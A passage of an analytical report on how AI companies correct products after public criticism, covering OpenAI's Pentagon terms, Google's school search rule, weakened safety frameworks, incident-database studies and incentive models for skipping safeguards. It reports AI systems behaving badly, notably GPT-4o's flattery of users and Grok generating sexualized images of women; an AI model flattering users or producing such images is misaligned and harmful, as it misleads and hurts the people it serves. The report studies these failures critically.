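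Laperruque considers the exclusion of intelligence agencies a meaningful restriction, though he asks whether another part of the Pentagon could run a task on an agency's behalf. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract at all. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) discloses that Carson cofounded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not a neutral critic. But OpenAI could have answered him by publishing the clause. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, then told a user on X that she was not obligated to share contract language.

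### What the contract papers revealed

The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an OpenAI amendment dated February 27 with a section called "System Oversight," which the government had blacked out entirely. OpenAI told The Intercept that its three red lines "are also reflected in our signed agreement." That may well be true, but the amendment predates the new surveillance wording by three days, and The Intercept describes no signed copy of that wording.

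Another document included a clause asking OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI said this was an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the clause, and that the final contract did not contain it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation while the department investigated. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because negotiators exchange drafts. But if the government's lawyer could not immediately tell which text was in force, the public has little chance of knowing what the March amendment achieved.

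Altman defended the amendment with the usual argument for iterative deployment, saying OpenAI would "learn and refine as we go." The argument works poorly for classified systems, because only the government and OpenAI's cleared staff can see what a model does on a classified network. Users found GPT-4o's flattery because they could see its answers.

The agreement survived. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in October that the military was relying more broadly on OpenAI while still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. A federal judge overturned Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk in August, according to The Intercept, but Anthropic lost a legal challenge to such a designation in September (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The rulings probably concern different designations,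 since the government had used two statutes and Anthropic planned challenges in separate courts.

### OpenAI's nonprofit control and adult mode

OpenAI had already reversed a larger decision in May 2025, under pressure from officials with the power to stop it. The company began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit business that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public mission alongside profit. Former employees and other critics argued that this would remove the main legal guarantee that OpenAI would put its mission ahead of its investors.

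Critics took their case to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court to protect charitable assets. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general.

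Despite the concession, investors got much of what they wanted. OpenAI converted the business and replaced capped profits with ordinary shares. When it completed the change in October 2025, the nonprofit held about a quarter of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general also obtained written conditions, including one that let the nonprofit's safety committee keep its authority to halt a release. Critics could still doubt how independently the nonprofit would act, since most of its directors also sat on the company's board. But the terms gave them more assurance than a statement on social media, because two public officials had negotiated them and could respond if OpenAI broke them.

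In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting that December, on the principle that OpenAI should treat adults as adults. The Raine family had filed its lawsuit less than two months earlier, and critics questioned whether OpenAI could keep minors out and prevent unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The company postponed the feature, known as adult mode, then shelved it in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, The Next Web reported.

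Insiders had an advantage over outside critics because they could object before anyone had used the product. Money probably mattered too. OpenAI decided that month to close Sora for commercial reasons, and a risky feature that had earned nothing was easy to give up. The company had not promised never to offer erotica, so it could still revive the idea later.

### Google's rule for schools

Some supposed reversals leave the disputed policy in place. On November 3, 2026, Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told the New York Times that students whose schools banned Google's AI services would "not have access to search." New York City had recently banned AI tools for students through eighth grade, and its mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using monopoly power to force AI into public schools.

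Google responded on X, apparently the same day, that its announcement gave schools "more choice, not less." Yildirim (2026) reports in *Google Tries to Walk Back Controversial School AI Policy Following Political Backlash* that from early 2027, Search, the Gemini chatbot and Gemini Notebook will be off by default for students through twelfth grade. Schools can turn on each one separately, so they can have Search without the Gemini chatbot. But Search includes AI Overviews, which are generated summaries, and a chatbot-like AI Mode, and Google did not offer schools a version without them.

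Google did make one change that addressed part of the criticism. It said AI Mode and AI Overviews would guide students through problems step by step instead of giving quick answers, starting with a pilot in some US schools that month. Common Sense Media had reported that AI Mode completed every homework assignment its researchers gave it. The group had rated Search's AI features an "unacceptable risk" for minors because of this and more serious failures, including missed signs of suicidal thinking. Guided answers may help with the homework problem, but they don't help a school that has decided young children should not use generative AI.

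Rogelberg (2026) reported on November 6, in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*, that the central rule still stood, as did Carrillo (2026) a week later in *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* On December 1, Merod (2026) reported growing opposition from school district leaders and policymakers in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* Google could still change the policy before it takes effect.

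### Safety commitments that stayed weaker

Criticism achieved less when OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

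The clause has a reasonable rationale. If anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to give the same help, but the refusal inconveniences its legitimate users just as much. Even so, a second dangerous system can add to the risk, since it may be more capable, easier to use or available to people who could not get the first.

Critics saw a race to the bottom, in which one company's lapse would give the next a reason to lower its own standards. OpenAI itself would decide whether the conditions were met. It promised to announce an adjustment, but outsiders could probably object only after it had made the decision. There is no sign that OpenAI has withdrawn the clause.

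Anthropic made a bigger change on February 24, 2026, three days before the Pentagon punished it for keeping its limits on surveillance and weapons. Under its framework, it had been committed since 2023 to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. In the new version, Anthropic dropped the commitment to do this unilaterally, separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt, and promised regular public reports on risk.

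Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. On this view, a pause by the most careful developer lets less careful ones set the pace and the standards. The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than its competitors and making them safer by staying at the frontier, both of which are hard for outsiders to verify.

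The argument against the change is that a unilateral commitment is valuable because it holds even when others do not follow. A company that will pause only when its competitors do has promised little more than competition would already allow. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's reasons understandable but worried that danger could now grow gradually, without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic can still choose to delay a model, but it has not restored the obligation to do so that its critics wanted.

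### Why some criticism worked

The six decisions differ in who could put pressure on the company and in what it would have lost by giving way.

| Decision | Strongest pressure | What giving way would cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Pentagon terms | Users and staff | Little, if the Pentagon planned no such surveillance | Amended in three days |
| End of OpenAI's nonprofit control | Two attorneys general | Some control, but few of the investors' financial gains | Reversed in about four months |
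| OpenAI's adult mode | Staff, advisers and investors | Future revenue from an unreleased feature | Shelved after five months |
| Google's school policy | Politicians and school districts | A separate version of Search without AI | Main rule unchanged so far |
| OpenAI's clause on other developers | Outside researchers | Freedom to respond to competitors | Unchanged |
| End of Anthropic's pause commitment | Outside researchers | Possibly its place at the frontier | Unchanged |

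Whether a decision had identifiable victims does not explain the pattern well. Victims mattered greatly for Grok and the teen chatbots, but nobody could name an American whom the Pentagon had watched with OpenAI's models, and the nonprofit dispute had no individual victims. When the harm occurs explains a little more. Any harm the two framework changes might cause is in the future and may never happen, so critics have no example to show. The harm from military surveillance was also in the future, though, and people could easily imagine being its target.

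How easily customers can leave helps explain the difference between OpenAI and Google. A ChatGPT user could switch to Claude in a minute, and many did. An angry school district that relies on Google's software is less likely to leave, because it would have to find replacement software and retrain teachers. Customers rarely cancel a subscription over a clause in a safety framework, partly because few of them read these documents.

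Staff protest alone was a weaker form of pressure. Google signed its own agreement for classified work in 2026 and kept it, although an open letter against military use gathered about a thousand signatures, according to Fortune (2026). A 2018 petition with four times as many signatures had helped end a military contract. One of Fortune's sources said that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organize.

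The explanation that best fits these results is that critics most easily win the changes that constrain a company least. OpenAI could easily amend its Pentagon terms because the Pentagon did not regard the new words as a loss. An official told Axios the additions showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place." Restoring Anthropic's pause commitment would also take only a few sentences, but it might one day require the company to stop training while its competitors continued.

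The nonprofit case is the main exception, because OpenAI gave up something it had wanted and officials could enforce the result. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a different kind of exception, because the company refused to give up its two limits even though the government had far more power over it than any group of users did, and used that power. Its leaders' convictions and the public support it gained by refusing probably both mattered. Six cases are too few to separate these causes, especially since several were present at once.

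Legal leverage over safety frameworks is still limited. Under California's SB 53, a developer can now face legal consequences for breaking a published commitment. But the law lets companies decide most of what their frameworks contain, and a developer that no longer wants to keep a promise can rewrite its framework first.

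## How often companies correct themselves, how fast and how far

OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract within three days of announcing it, while Google has kept its rule for schools. A few well-known disputes cannot show which outcome is more common. Several research teams have studied the question using public databases of AI incidents, whose editors rely mostly on news reports. Their headline figures range from about 1 percent to about 70 percent, mainly because each team counted something different.

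### What followed 1,060 incidents

*What Comes After Harm?*, by Sijia Xiao and colleagues, provides the most useful count. It covers all 1,060 complete entries that AIAAIC, a volunteer-run repository of AI controversies, had received before December 2024. In 671 of them, someone had taken concrete action, such as paying a refund, redesigning a product or opening an investigation that had consequences. The researchers developed a list of ten kinds of response from a random sample of 200 of these, and found no new kinds when they checked another 20.

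The responses were grouped by purpose. Public outcry and statements acknowledge a harm, investigations and lawsuits assign responsibility for it, penalties and compensation remedy it, and reforms are meant to prevent a repeat.

The researchers then gave the summaries and linked articles to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, because coding every entry by hand would have taken too long. The model listed who had done what and marked whether each of the ten responses had occurred.

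| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statement from those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% |
| Content removed or product recalled | 121 | 11% |
| Penalty | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 112 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Product or feature ended | 47 | 4% |

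One incident can appear in several rows. Overall, 15 percent of incidents brought some remedy and 28 percent some reform.

AI companies made statements in 489 incidents (51 percent) but changed a design in only 109. The statements include denials as well as apologies, so the 51 percent does not measure how often companies admitted fault. They also include Tesla's release of vehicle logs suggesting that a driver had caused a crash.

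The 28 percent for reform is too high a measure of how often companies correct themselves, because it includes new laws and apparently also takedowns of content, which leave the system unchanged. The 11 percent for design changes is closer, but in some incidents the developer had little to fix. For instance, a German magazine published a fake interview that it had generated with AI, and fired its editor.

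The language model also made mistakes. In a check of 200 codings, 20 for each kind of response, it agreed with human coders on 87 percent of actions. For design changes, it got four of the 20 wrong, so the true number of design changes could be well above or below 112.

Relying on press coverage biases the sample in two directions. Corrections would look more common than they are because journalists prefer dramatic cases, and a company under heavy scrutiny is probably more likely to act. But reporters seldom return months later to cover a quiet fix, and companies fix some faults without telling anyone, which would make corrections look too rare. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge both biases and cannot say which is larger.

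### Why other counts differ so much

In *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues used an OpenAI model to search 9,705 news articles about AI incidents for any action taken in response. They found such action in 6,893 articles, or 71 percent. This percentage doesn't measure how often companies correct themselves, because a famous incident can generate dozens of articles and the actions counted include court cases, fines and "Avoidance & Denial," in which a company rejects responsibility and changes nothing.

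*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found a much lower rate in a different collection, the AI Incident Database. Its editors had tagged a response in 48 of the 962 entries examined, or 5 percent. The editors began tagging in 2023 and meant the tag for official, voluntary acknowledgments from whoever built or ran the system, but only five of the 163 tagged reports met that standard. The others recorded what victims and lawmakers did, or what a company told a journalist or regulator who asked. Xiao and colleagues counted companies' replies to journalists and regulators as statements, which explains much of the gap between their 51 percent and this 5 percent.

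Richards and colleagues complain that even the official responses gave no detail about what the company had learned. But for Gemini's images, they describe Google's short statement on X and not the longer post in which Raghavan explained the two faults, which shows that a database can easily omit the better of two responses. They also found tentative evidence that organizations receive more substantial responses than individual users, which fits how quickly talent agencies and publishers got results from OpenAI and Meta.

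Researchers sometimes disagree about what a company changed, even in a well-known case. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* reports that the airline then updated the system, but Popchanovska and colleagues report that it suspended the chatbot.

### Concessions that come late or do not last

Large counts show whether a response occurred but little about how the parties reached it. For *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Yulu Pi and colleagues traced 43 disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of a company or public body. They found six ways in which institutions respond to such demands:

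- They deny responsibility. Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, argued that its customers made the hiring decisions.
- They deny or downplay the harm. The robotaxi company Cruise at first did not tell California regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian.
- They restrict who can challenge them, and where. The facial recognition company Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York.
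- They justify the algorithm. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called a system that had downgraded students' exam results "robust."
- They avoid scrutiny. Idaho claimed that its formula for disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret.
- They make a strategic concession or delay. Amazon appealed a French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and continued the practice in the meantime.

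The last response is the closest to a walk-back. An institution may relieve the pressure without changing much by making an exception for the person who complained, adjusting a detail, or promising a reform and postponing it. Meta's removal of the word "train" from its business terms could be an example.

Five factors shaped the outcomes. Critics did better when the harm was tangible and traceable to someone, when they formed a visible coalition, and when the institution had a cheap alternative. Outcomes also depended on whether anyone could enforce a decision and how critics framed the problem. Strength in one factor did not make up for weakness in another. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion, while Clearview has largely avoided paying European countries' privacy fines by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction. Critics of both companies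 were organized and had documented the harm, but only the authors had a court that could make the company pay.

The researchers coded 13 of the 43 disputes as ending in the year they began, three of them with only a symbolic result. Another 16 were still open in 2026. The British government withdrew the exam algorithm within days because the harm was obvious and teachers' grades could replace it.

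Even a clear victory can be incomplete or later reversed. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and five years later voters weakened the city's oversight of police surveillance. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace its budget formula. In March 2025 a court held the responsible department in contempt because it still had not done so.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 systems that critics wanted to abolish, 24 of which had been abandoned in at least one place. It divides the process into discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and "death," the period after the owner gives up the system. The study selected well-documented campaigns, so its 60 percent success rate can't be applied to campaigns in general.

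Their comparison of fast and slow cases is more informative. Consumer products were withdrawn sooner than systems that governments used on people who did not know about them, and a stand-alone chatbot was easier to drop than software on which other processes depended. Decisions that a court or agency had to force took years. Companies also responded faster to criticism that had spread widely online. By these standards, most of the products that AI companies have withdrawn were easy cases. For example, Meta could remove one Instagram feature in an afternoon because nothing else depended on it.

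Johnson and colleagues also found that after a system was shut down, most owners did not review the decisions it had already made, and some products returned elsewhere. PredPol, which sold crime prediction software to police, changed its name to Geolitica a month after Los Angeles stopped using the software, and kept other cities as customers.

### What companies tell their investors

A company can also correct what it discloses. American securities law requires listed companies to describe the risks a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risk sections the companies involved had filed before and after each one. They coded the data with Anthropic's Claude models and checked samples by hand.

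In 950 cases, half of the total, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk before or after the incident. In 845, the company already disclosed that type and continued to do so. Companies added the missing type afterward in only 99 cases. They revised a risk passage to mention the technology, product or harm involved after 23 incidents, about 1 percent, and reported the incident themselves in 33 cases. The filings covered two-thirds of the system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but just 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation.

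A company can fix a product without telling investors, so these figures do not measure how often companies fix their products. Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after the 2023 accident, under pressure from regulators. The figures do show that companies rarely mention a particular failure in the public documents where a false statement carries legal liability. Disclosure has improved somewhat, with the share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed falling from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But Allmendinger and colleagues counted even a general warning as disclosure. Their sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

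### Fourteen corrections compared

None of these studies measured the number of days between a launch and its correction. The table below gives that number for 14 well-documented cases. The last column gives the most likely failure in review, or "unclear" where the public evidence does not settle it.

| Case | Launch or announcement | First correction | Days between | Who found the problem | What changed | Did outsiders test the result? | Review |
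|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for minors | November 2022 | September 2025 | About 34 months | Testers, a victim's parents | Parental controls, later a teen version | Yes, and found serious gaps | Unclear |
| Character.AI for minors | Before March 2024 | October 2024 | At least 7 months | A victim's mother | Warnings, later no open-ended chat | Yes, and judged it unsafe for minors | Unclear |
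| Meta's chatbots for minors | Early 2024 | August 2025 | About 19 months | Staff, then reporters | Guidelines, later access to characters | No, Meta kept the new guidelines private | Overruled |
| Gemini's images of people | Early February 2024 | February 22, 2024 | About 21 | Users | Feature paused, then rebuilt | Google named no tester | Missed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 | Policy researchers | Short report, then a longer one | Critics read it and called it sparse | Accepted |
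| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | April 27, 2025 | 3 | Users | System prompt, then a rollback | No | Overruled |
| Removal of GPT-4o | August 7, 2025 | Within 24 hours | 1 | Users | Subscribers got the old model back | Users could see it | Unclear |
| Sora 2, characters | September 30, 2025 | October 3, 2025 | 3 | Studios and agencies | Promised controls, later blocks | OpenAI named no tester | Accepted |
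| Sora 2, living people | September 30, 2025 | By October 20, 2025 | Up to 20 | An actor | Stronger guardrails | OpenAI named no tester | Unclear |
| Grok's image editing | Unclear; surge from December 31, 2025 | January 8 or 9, 2026 | 8 or 9 from the surge | Users and researchers | Paywall, then limits on X | Yes, and found serious gaps | Overruled |
| OpenAI's Pentagon terms | February 27, 2026 | March 2, 2026 | 3 | Lawyers, users and staff | New clauses | No, the full contract is secret | Accepted |
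| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | June 9, 2026 | June 10, 2026 | 1 | Readers of the system card | Users now see the safeguard | No | Accepted |
| Muse Image | July 7, 2026 | July 10, 2026 | 3 | Agency, union and users | Feature removed | Users could see it | Accepted |
| Meta's business terms | By October 15, 2026 | October 16, 2026 | 1 from the first press report | Reporters | Narrower wording, later a pause | Reporters read it and found it still broad | Unclear |

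Six of the 14 corrections came within three days of the launch or announcement. In each, critics could point to the problem in public, and the company could respond by changing a setting, a sentence or a promise. The three cases about minors took much longer, but those intervals include the time outsiders took to notice the harm as well as the time the company took to act. For example, OpenAI released parental controls almost three years after it launched ChatGPT, but less than two months after the first published tests with invented teenagers.

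Measuring speed by the date of the first correction can also make a company look faster than it was. The rollback of GPT-4o, Altman's promise about Sora's characters and Grok's paywall all came quickly, but each only began a correction that took weeks or months.

Independent testers tried the corrected product in three cases and found serious problems each time. Testers tend to choose products they already distrust, so the other corrections may have worked better. But none of the corrections has fully passed an outside test, except for changes that users can confirm at a glance, such as a removed feature or a restored menu item.

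The table omits decisions that critics failed to change, such as Google's school rule, OpenAI's clause on other developers and the end of Anthropic's pause commitment. If it included them, the typical delay would be longer and still growing. The table also omits two plans that OpenAI abandoned before carrying them out, its adult mode and the end of nonprofit control.

### What the record leaves out

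The 14 cases are few and were chosen because they were famous, so they can show that something happens but not how often. One case is enough to show that a company may launch a product despite its own experts' unease, or announce a fix that fails on most attempts. But the set cannot show that public criticism usually works. It also cannot show that outsiders find most faults, because a correction counts as a walk-back only if outsiders complained.

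The most serious omission is harm that nobody noticed. A job applicant ranked too low by a model never sees the ranking, and someone slowly isolated by a chatbot may be grateful to it. Such cases produce no screenshot or correction, so they appear in neither the table nor the incident databases. The people affected may also live where few reporters write in English, or have no union or lawyer to speak for them. The table also includes only American companies.

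The public record also leaves out successful reviews, so outsiders cannot tell excellent reviewers from useless ones by counting scandals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers catch 90 of 100 serious faults before launch, users find six of the remaining ten, and nobody notices the last four. The public record then contains six cases, all of them failures of review. A company whose products had only ten faults, and whose reviewers caught none of them, would have the same record if users again found six.

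### What companies knew before launch

The evidence points to one missed risk, three overruled warnings and five accepted risks among the 14 cases. The other five cases are unclear. Some of these labels are simplifications. For example, Grok's image editing was an overruled warning but also partly an accepted risk.

The count also depends on how each kind of failure becomes known. Accepted risks are the easiest to recognize. An overruled warning usually becomes public only through a leak, a lawsuit or an unusually frank post-mortem, so some of the five unclear cases may involve warnings that were never disclosed. A missed risk is the hardest to establish, because the company has to show that nobody raised it.

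Even so, in eight of the nine cases that allow a judgment, somebody inside the company at least suspected the problem before launch. This suggests that too few tests was not the main weakness in these reviews. Better tests might have helped with Gemini's images and GPT-4o, but with Sora 2's characters and Fable 5's hidden safeguard, the company already knew what it was releasing. In such cases, a reviewer would have needed the authority to stop or change the launch, or someone would have had to ask the people affected what they thought. Both take fewer resources than building a new evaluation, though a company may resist the first because it can delay the release.

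Reviewers at these companies may often stop launches, and the famous cases may be rare exceptions, but the companies have published too little to tell. Even the fullest account of a review among these cases, OpenAI's post-mortem on GPT-4o, covers only one update.

Publishing four numbers would help more than another apology: the number of launches that reviewers examined, the number they delayed or stopped, the number that managers approved despite an objection, and the number of those approved launches that later needed correcting. None of the companies in the table appears to publish these numbers.

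## Whether correction after the fact can govern AI companies

Since companies do not publish how often their reviewers stop a launch, the public influences AI products mainly by complaining after launch. This could still be an acceptable way to govern the companies if people noticed faults quickly, the companies fixed them well and nobody suffered much in the meantime.

### What correction after launch does well

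Some faults are too rare for a company to find in testing. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A team that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot, the dangerous answer appears about 100 times on the first day. Testers can improve their odds by writing difficult prompts, but they need some idea of what to look for.

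Software is also unusually easy to repair. A carmaker with a faulty brake has to ask every owner to bring the car in, and many never do, whereas OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions for all its users on a Sunday night. Public criticism can work almost as fast, but the law is much slower. X restricted Grok's image editing within two weeks of the surge, but Ofcom's case about it is still open after almost 11 months. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the regulator must let a company respond to a provisional decision before making a final one.

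Caution has downsides too, but they attract less attention because users can't post screenshots of a product that hasn't been released. If a company holds back a useful product for six weeks, its users lose six weeks of benefit. Anthropic's biology filter on Fable 5 sent people with harmless questions to a weaker model for two months. A reviewer who takes the blame for every bad launch but never for a needless delay will probably block too many launches.

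Institutions sometimes correct themselves quickly when the harm is plain and they have an easy alternative, as with Britain's exam algorithm. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* gives other examples, including the formula Stanford University used to distribute COVID-19 vaccines and a chatbot run by NEDA, an American eating disorders organization. But a NEDA vice president first accused a user of inventing the complaint about the chatbot.

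### Where it fails

Until the company fixes a fault, users and bystanders bear the harm. At the height of the Grok surge, each day of delay added roughly 200,000 sexualized images of women. Restricting the tool prevented new images but could not remove the copies people had saved.

A company can replace a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model once it has released the weights (the numbers that make the model work), because anyone who downloaded them can keep using the old version. If a model has already helped someone build a weapon, adding a safeguard later won't remove the weapon.

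Public attention is also scarce, and some groups attract it much more easily than others. When Meta launched Muse Image, actors had a union and talent agencies to speak for them, and they got results in three days. The people who accuse Workday's hiring software of discrimination include thousands of applicants to many employers. No single employer made all the decisions, and the applicants' dispute remains unresolved.

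Critics have the most trouble winning corrections when the harm has not happened yet. In *Push and Pushback*, Yulu Pi and colleagues examined campaigns against facial recognition in São Paulo's metro, against Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, and for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. All three had visible coalitions, but none got what it wanted. They were warning about future harm and asking institutions to give up something central to their plans. The most serious dangers people fear from AI also lie in the future, so public pressure is likely to be weakest where a mistake would do the most harm.

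Correction can also encourage carelessness. If an apology and a quick fix usually end the matter, a manager can answer any objection raised before launch by saying that the company will repair the product later. Whether this benefits the company depends on how much it gains by skipping a safeguard and how much it loses if people notice.

### When skipping a safeguard pays

In a simple model, a company skips a safeguard when

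gain from skipping it > chance of being noticed × (cost of backlash + cost of repair).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that building a safeguard would delay a product by six weeks. Skipping it brings the company $6 million in earlier sales and saves $4 million in development, for a gain of $10 million. The public has a 50 percent chance of noticing the resulting flaw. If it does, the backlash costs $8 million and the repair $4 million. The expected cost is 0.5 × ($8 million + $4 million) = $6 million, so skipping the safeguard leaves the company $4 million ahead on average.

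The company's calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. Suppose the flaw does $20 million of harm to outsiders if people notice it and the company fixes it, and $40 million if nobody ever notices. The average is $30 million, more than seven times what the company expects to gain. The harm is also greatest when nobody notices, which is when the company pays nothing.

The benefit to users of getting the product early is missing too. If that benefit outweighed the harm, society as a whole would gain from the early launch, though the people who benefited might not be the ones who were hurt.

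A liability rule would make the company pay for some of the harm. In this example, victims can sue only over harm they know about, so if they recover half of that harm, the expected cost rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = $5 million. If the law instead requires a five-week review before launch, and engineers can work on the safeguard during those weeks, skipping the safeguard gets the product out only one week sooner. That week is worth $1 million, so the total gain falls to $5 million.

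| Rule (invented figures, in millions) | Gain from skipping | Expected cost to the company | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability and no review | $10 | $6 | Skip the safeguard |
| Victims recover a tenth of the noticed harm | $10 | $7 | Skip the safeguard |
| Victims recover half of the noticed harm | $10 | $11 | Build the safeguard |
| Five-week review, no liability | $5 | $6 | Build the safeguard |

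Neither rule is enough when the harm is hard to see. If the chance that anyone notices it drops to 20 percent, the company's expected cost is $2.4 million without liability and $4.4 million when victims recover half. The company skips the safeguard under every rule in the table. To change that, the reviewer would need the power to refuse the launch.

The model also uses a fixed cost for a backlash, but the cost could be much higher if customers leave for good or stop believing what the company tells them. In this example, the safeguard pays for itself once the backlash costs more than $16 million, twice the original figure. The cost of lost trust varies a good deal. Researchers who rely on a model for their work may be slow to forgive secret interference, as Nathan Lambert was with Fable 5. ChatGPT's uninstalls surged over the Pentagon contract, but its audience remained far larger than Claude's.

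Companies also misjudge how likely harm is. OpenAI thought the GPT-4o update was good, and a larger fine would not have deterred its managers from releasing something they did not believe was dangerous. Competition can weaken deterrence by making an early launch more valuable, especially if a rival is about to release something similar. The people deciding may also care about the harm itself. Anthropic gave up government business to keep its limits on surveillance and weapons, which a company concerned only with short-term profit might not have done.

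### Evidence from other industries

Publicity can greatly improve safety when it follows an official inspection. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) stud. press releases from the US workplace safety agency, OSHA. From 2009, the agency generally issued one when the penalty at a workplace exceeded a set amount. Johnson compared the effects of cases just above and just below this cutoff, which were otherwise similar. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. OSHA would have needed about 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

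This is strong evidence that employers learn from a competitor's embarrassment. But OSHA could send inspectors into the workplace and had a legal standard to apply, while critics of AI companies often have only the finished product and a screenshot.

Another well-known study, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003), found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent after Los Angeles County required restaurants to display hygiene grades. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The drop came from the end of a large salmonella outbreak that had raised illness across Southern California before the policy began. Similarly, when an AI company reports fewer bad answers after a fix,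 some of the decline might have happened anyway, because scandals tend to come when misuse is at its peak.

Research on car recalls suggests that companies learn from them, though it is less conclusive. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, followed 27 car makes from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls preceded fewer injuries and fewer later recalls. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, found that carmakers that recalled cars voluntarily had fewer involuntary recalls afterward than those that regulators had pushed into recalls. Haunschild and Rhee attributed this partly to companies learning less deeply when they are forced to act.

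Neither study assigned recalls at random, so better-run carmakers may have been more willing to recall their cars. Most reversals by AI companies also fall between the two categories, because the companies made them under pressure but without a regulator's order.

The closest evidence comes from AI itself. A 2018 audit found that facial analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii often misidentified the sex of dark-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the companies' new versions and found that error rates for dark-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percent. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for the same group.

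Nobody had measured earlier versions of Amazon's and Kairos' products, so these may have improved as well. But they were still far behind, which suggests that companies mostly fixed the products that were publicly named. OSHA's press releases had a wider effect, perhaps because other employers knew that an inspector could visit them next. Unlike Grok's critics, Raji and Buolamwini could also run the same test before and after the correction.

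### Laws on review before launch

Several laws now require companies to assess an AI product or publish safety information by the time they release it. The laws differ in what they cover and in whether anyone can stop a launch.

| Rule | When it acts | Has it changed an AI launch? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Requires a risk assessment before a significant change, but Ofcom usually investigates afterward | No known case |
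| EU data protection law | Requires an assessment before high-risk uses of personal data | Yes, Google's Bard in 2023 |
| California's SB 53 | Requires a published framework, and a report by the time of launch | No known case |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Before launch and throughout the model's life | No known case |
| US Federal Trade Commission | After a suspected violation | No known case |

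A privacy law produced the clearest success. In June 2023 Google planned to release its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, in the European Union. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that Google had not yet given it a data protection assessment. Google postponed the release and launched Bard there a month later, with more information for users and more control over their data. The regulator stepped in before Bard was available to users in the EU. But it was examining privacy, so its review might not have found flattery or historical inaccuracies.

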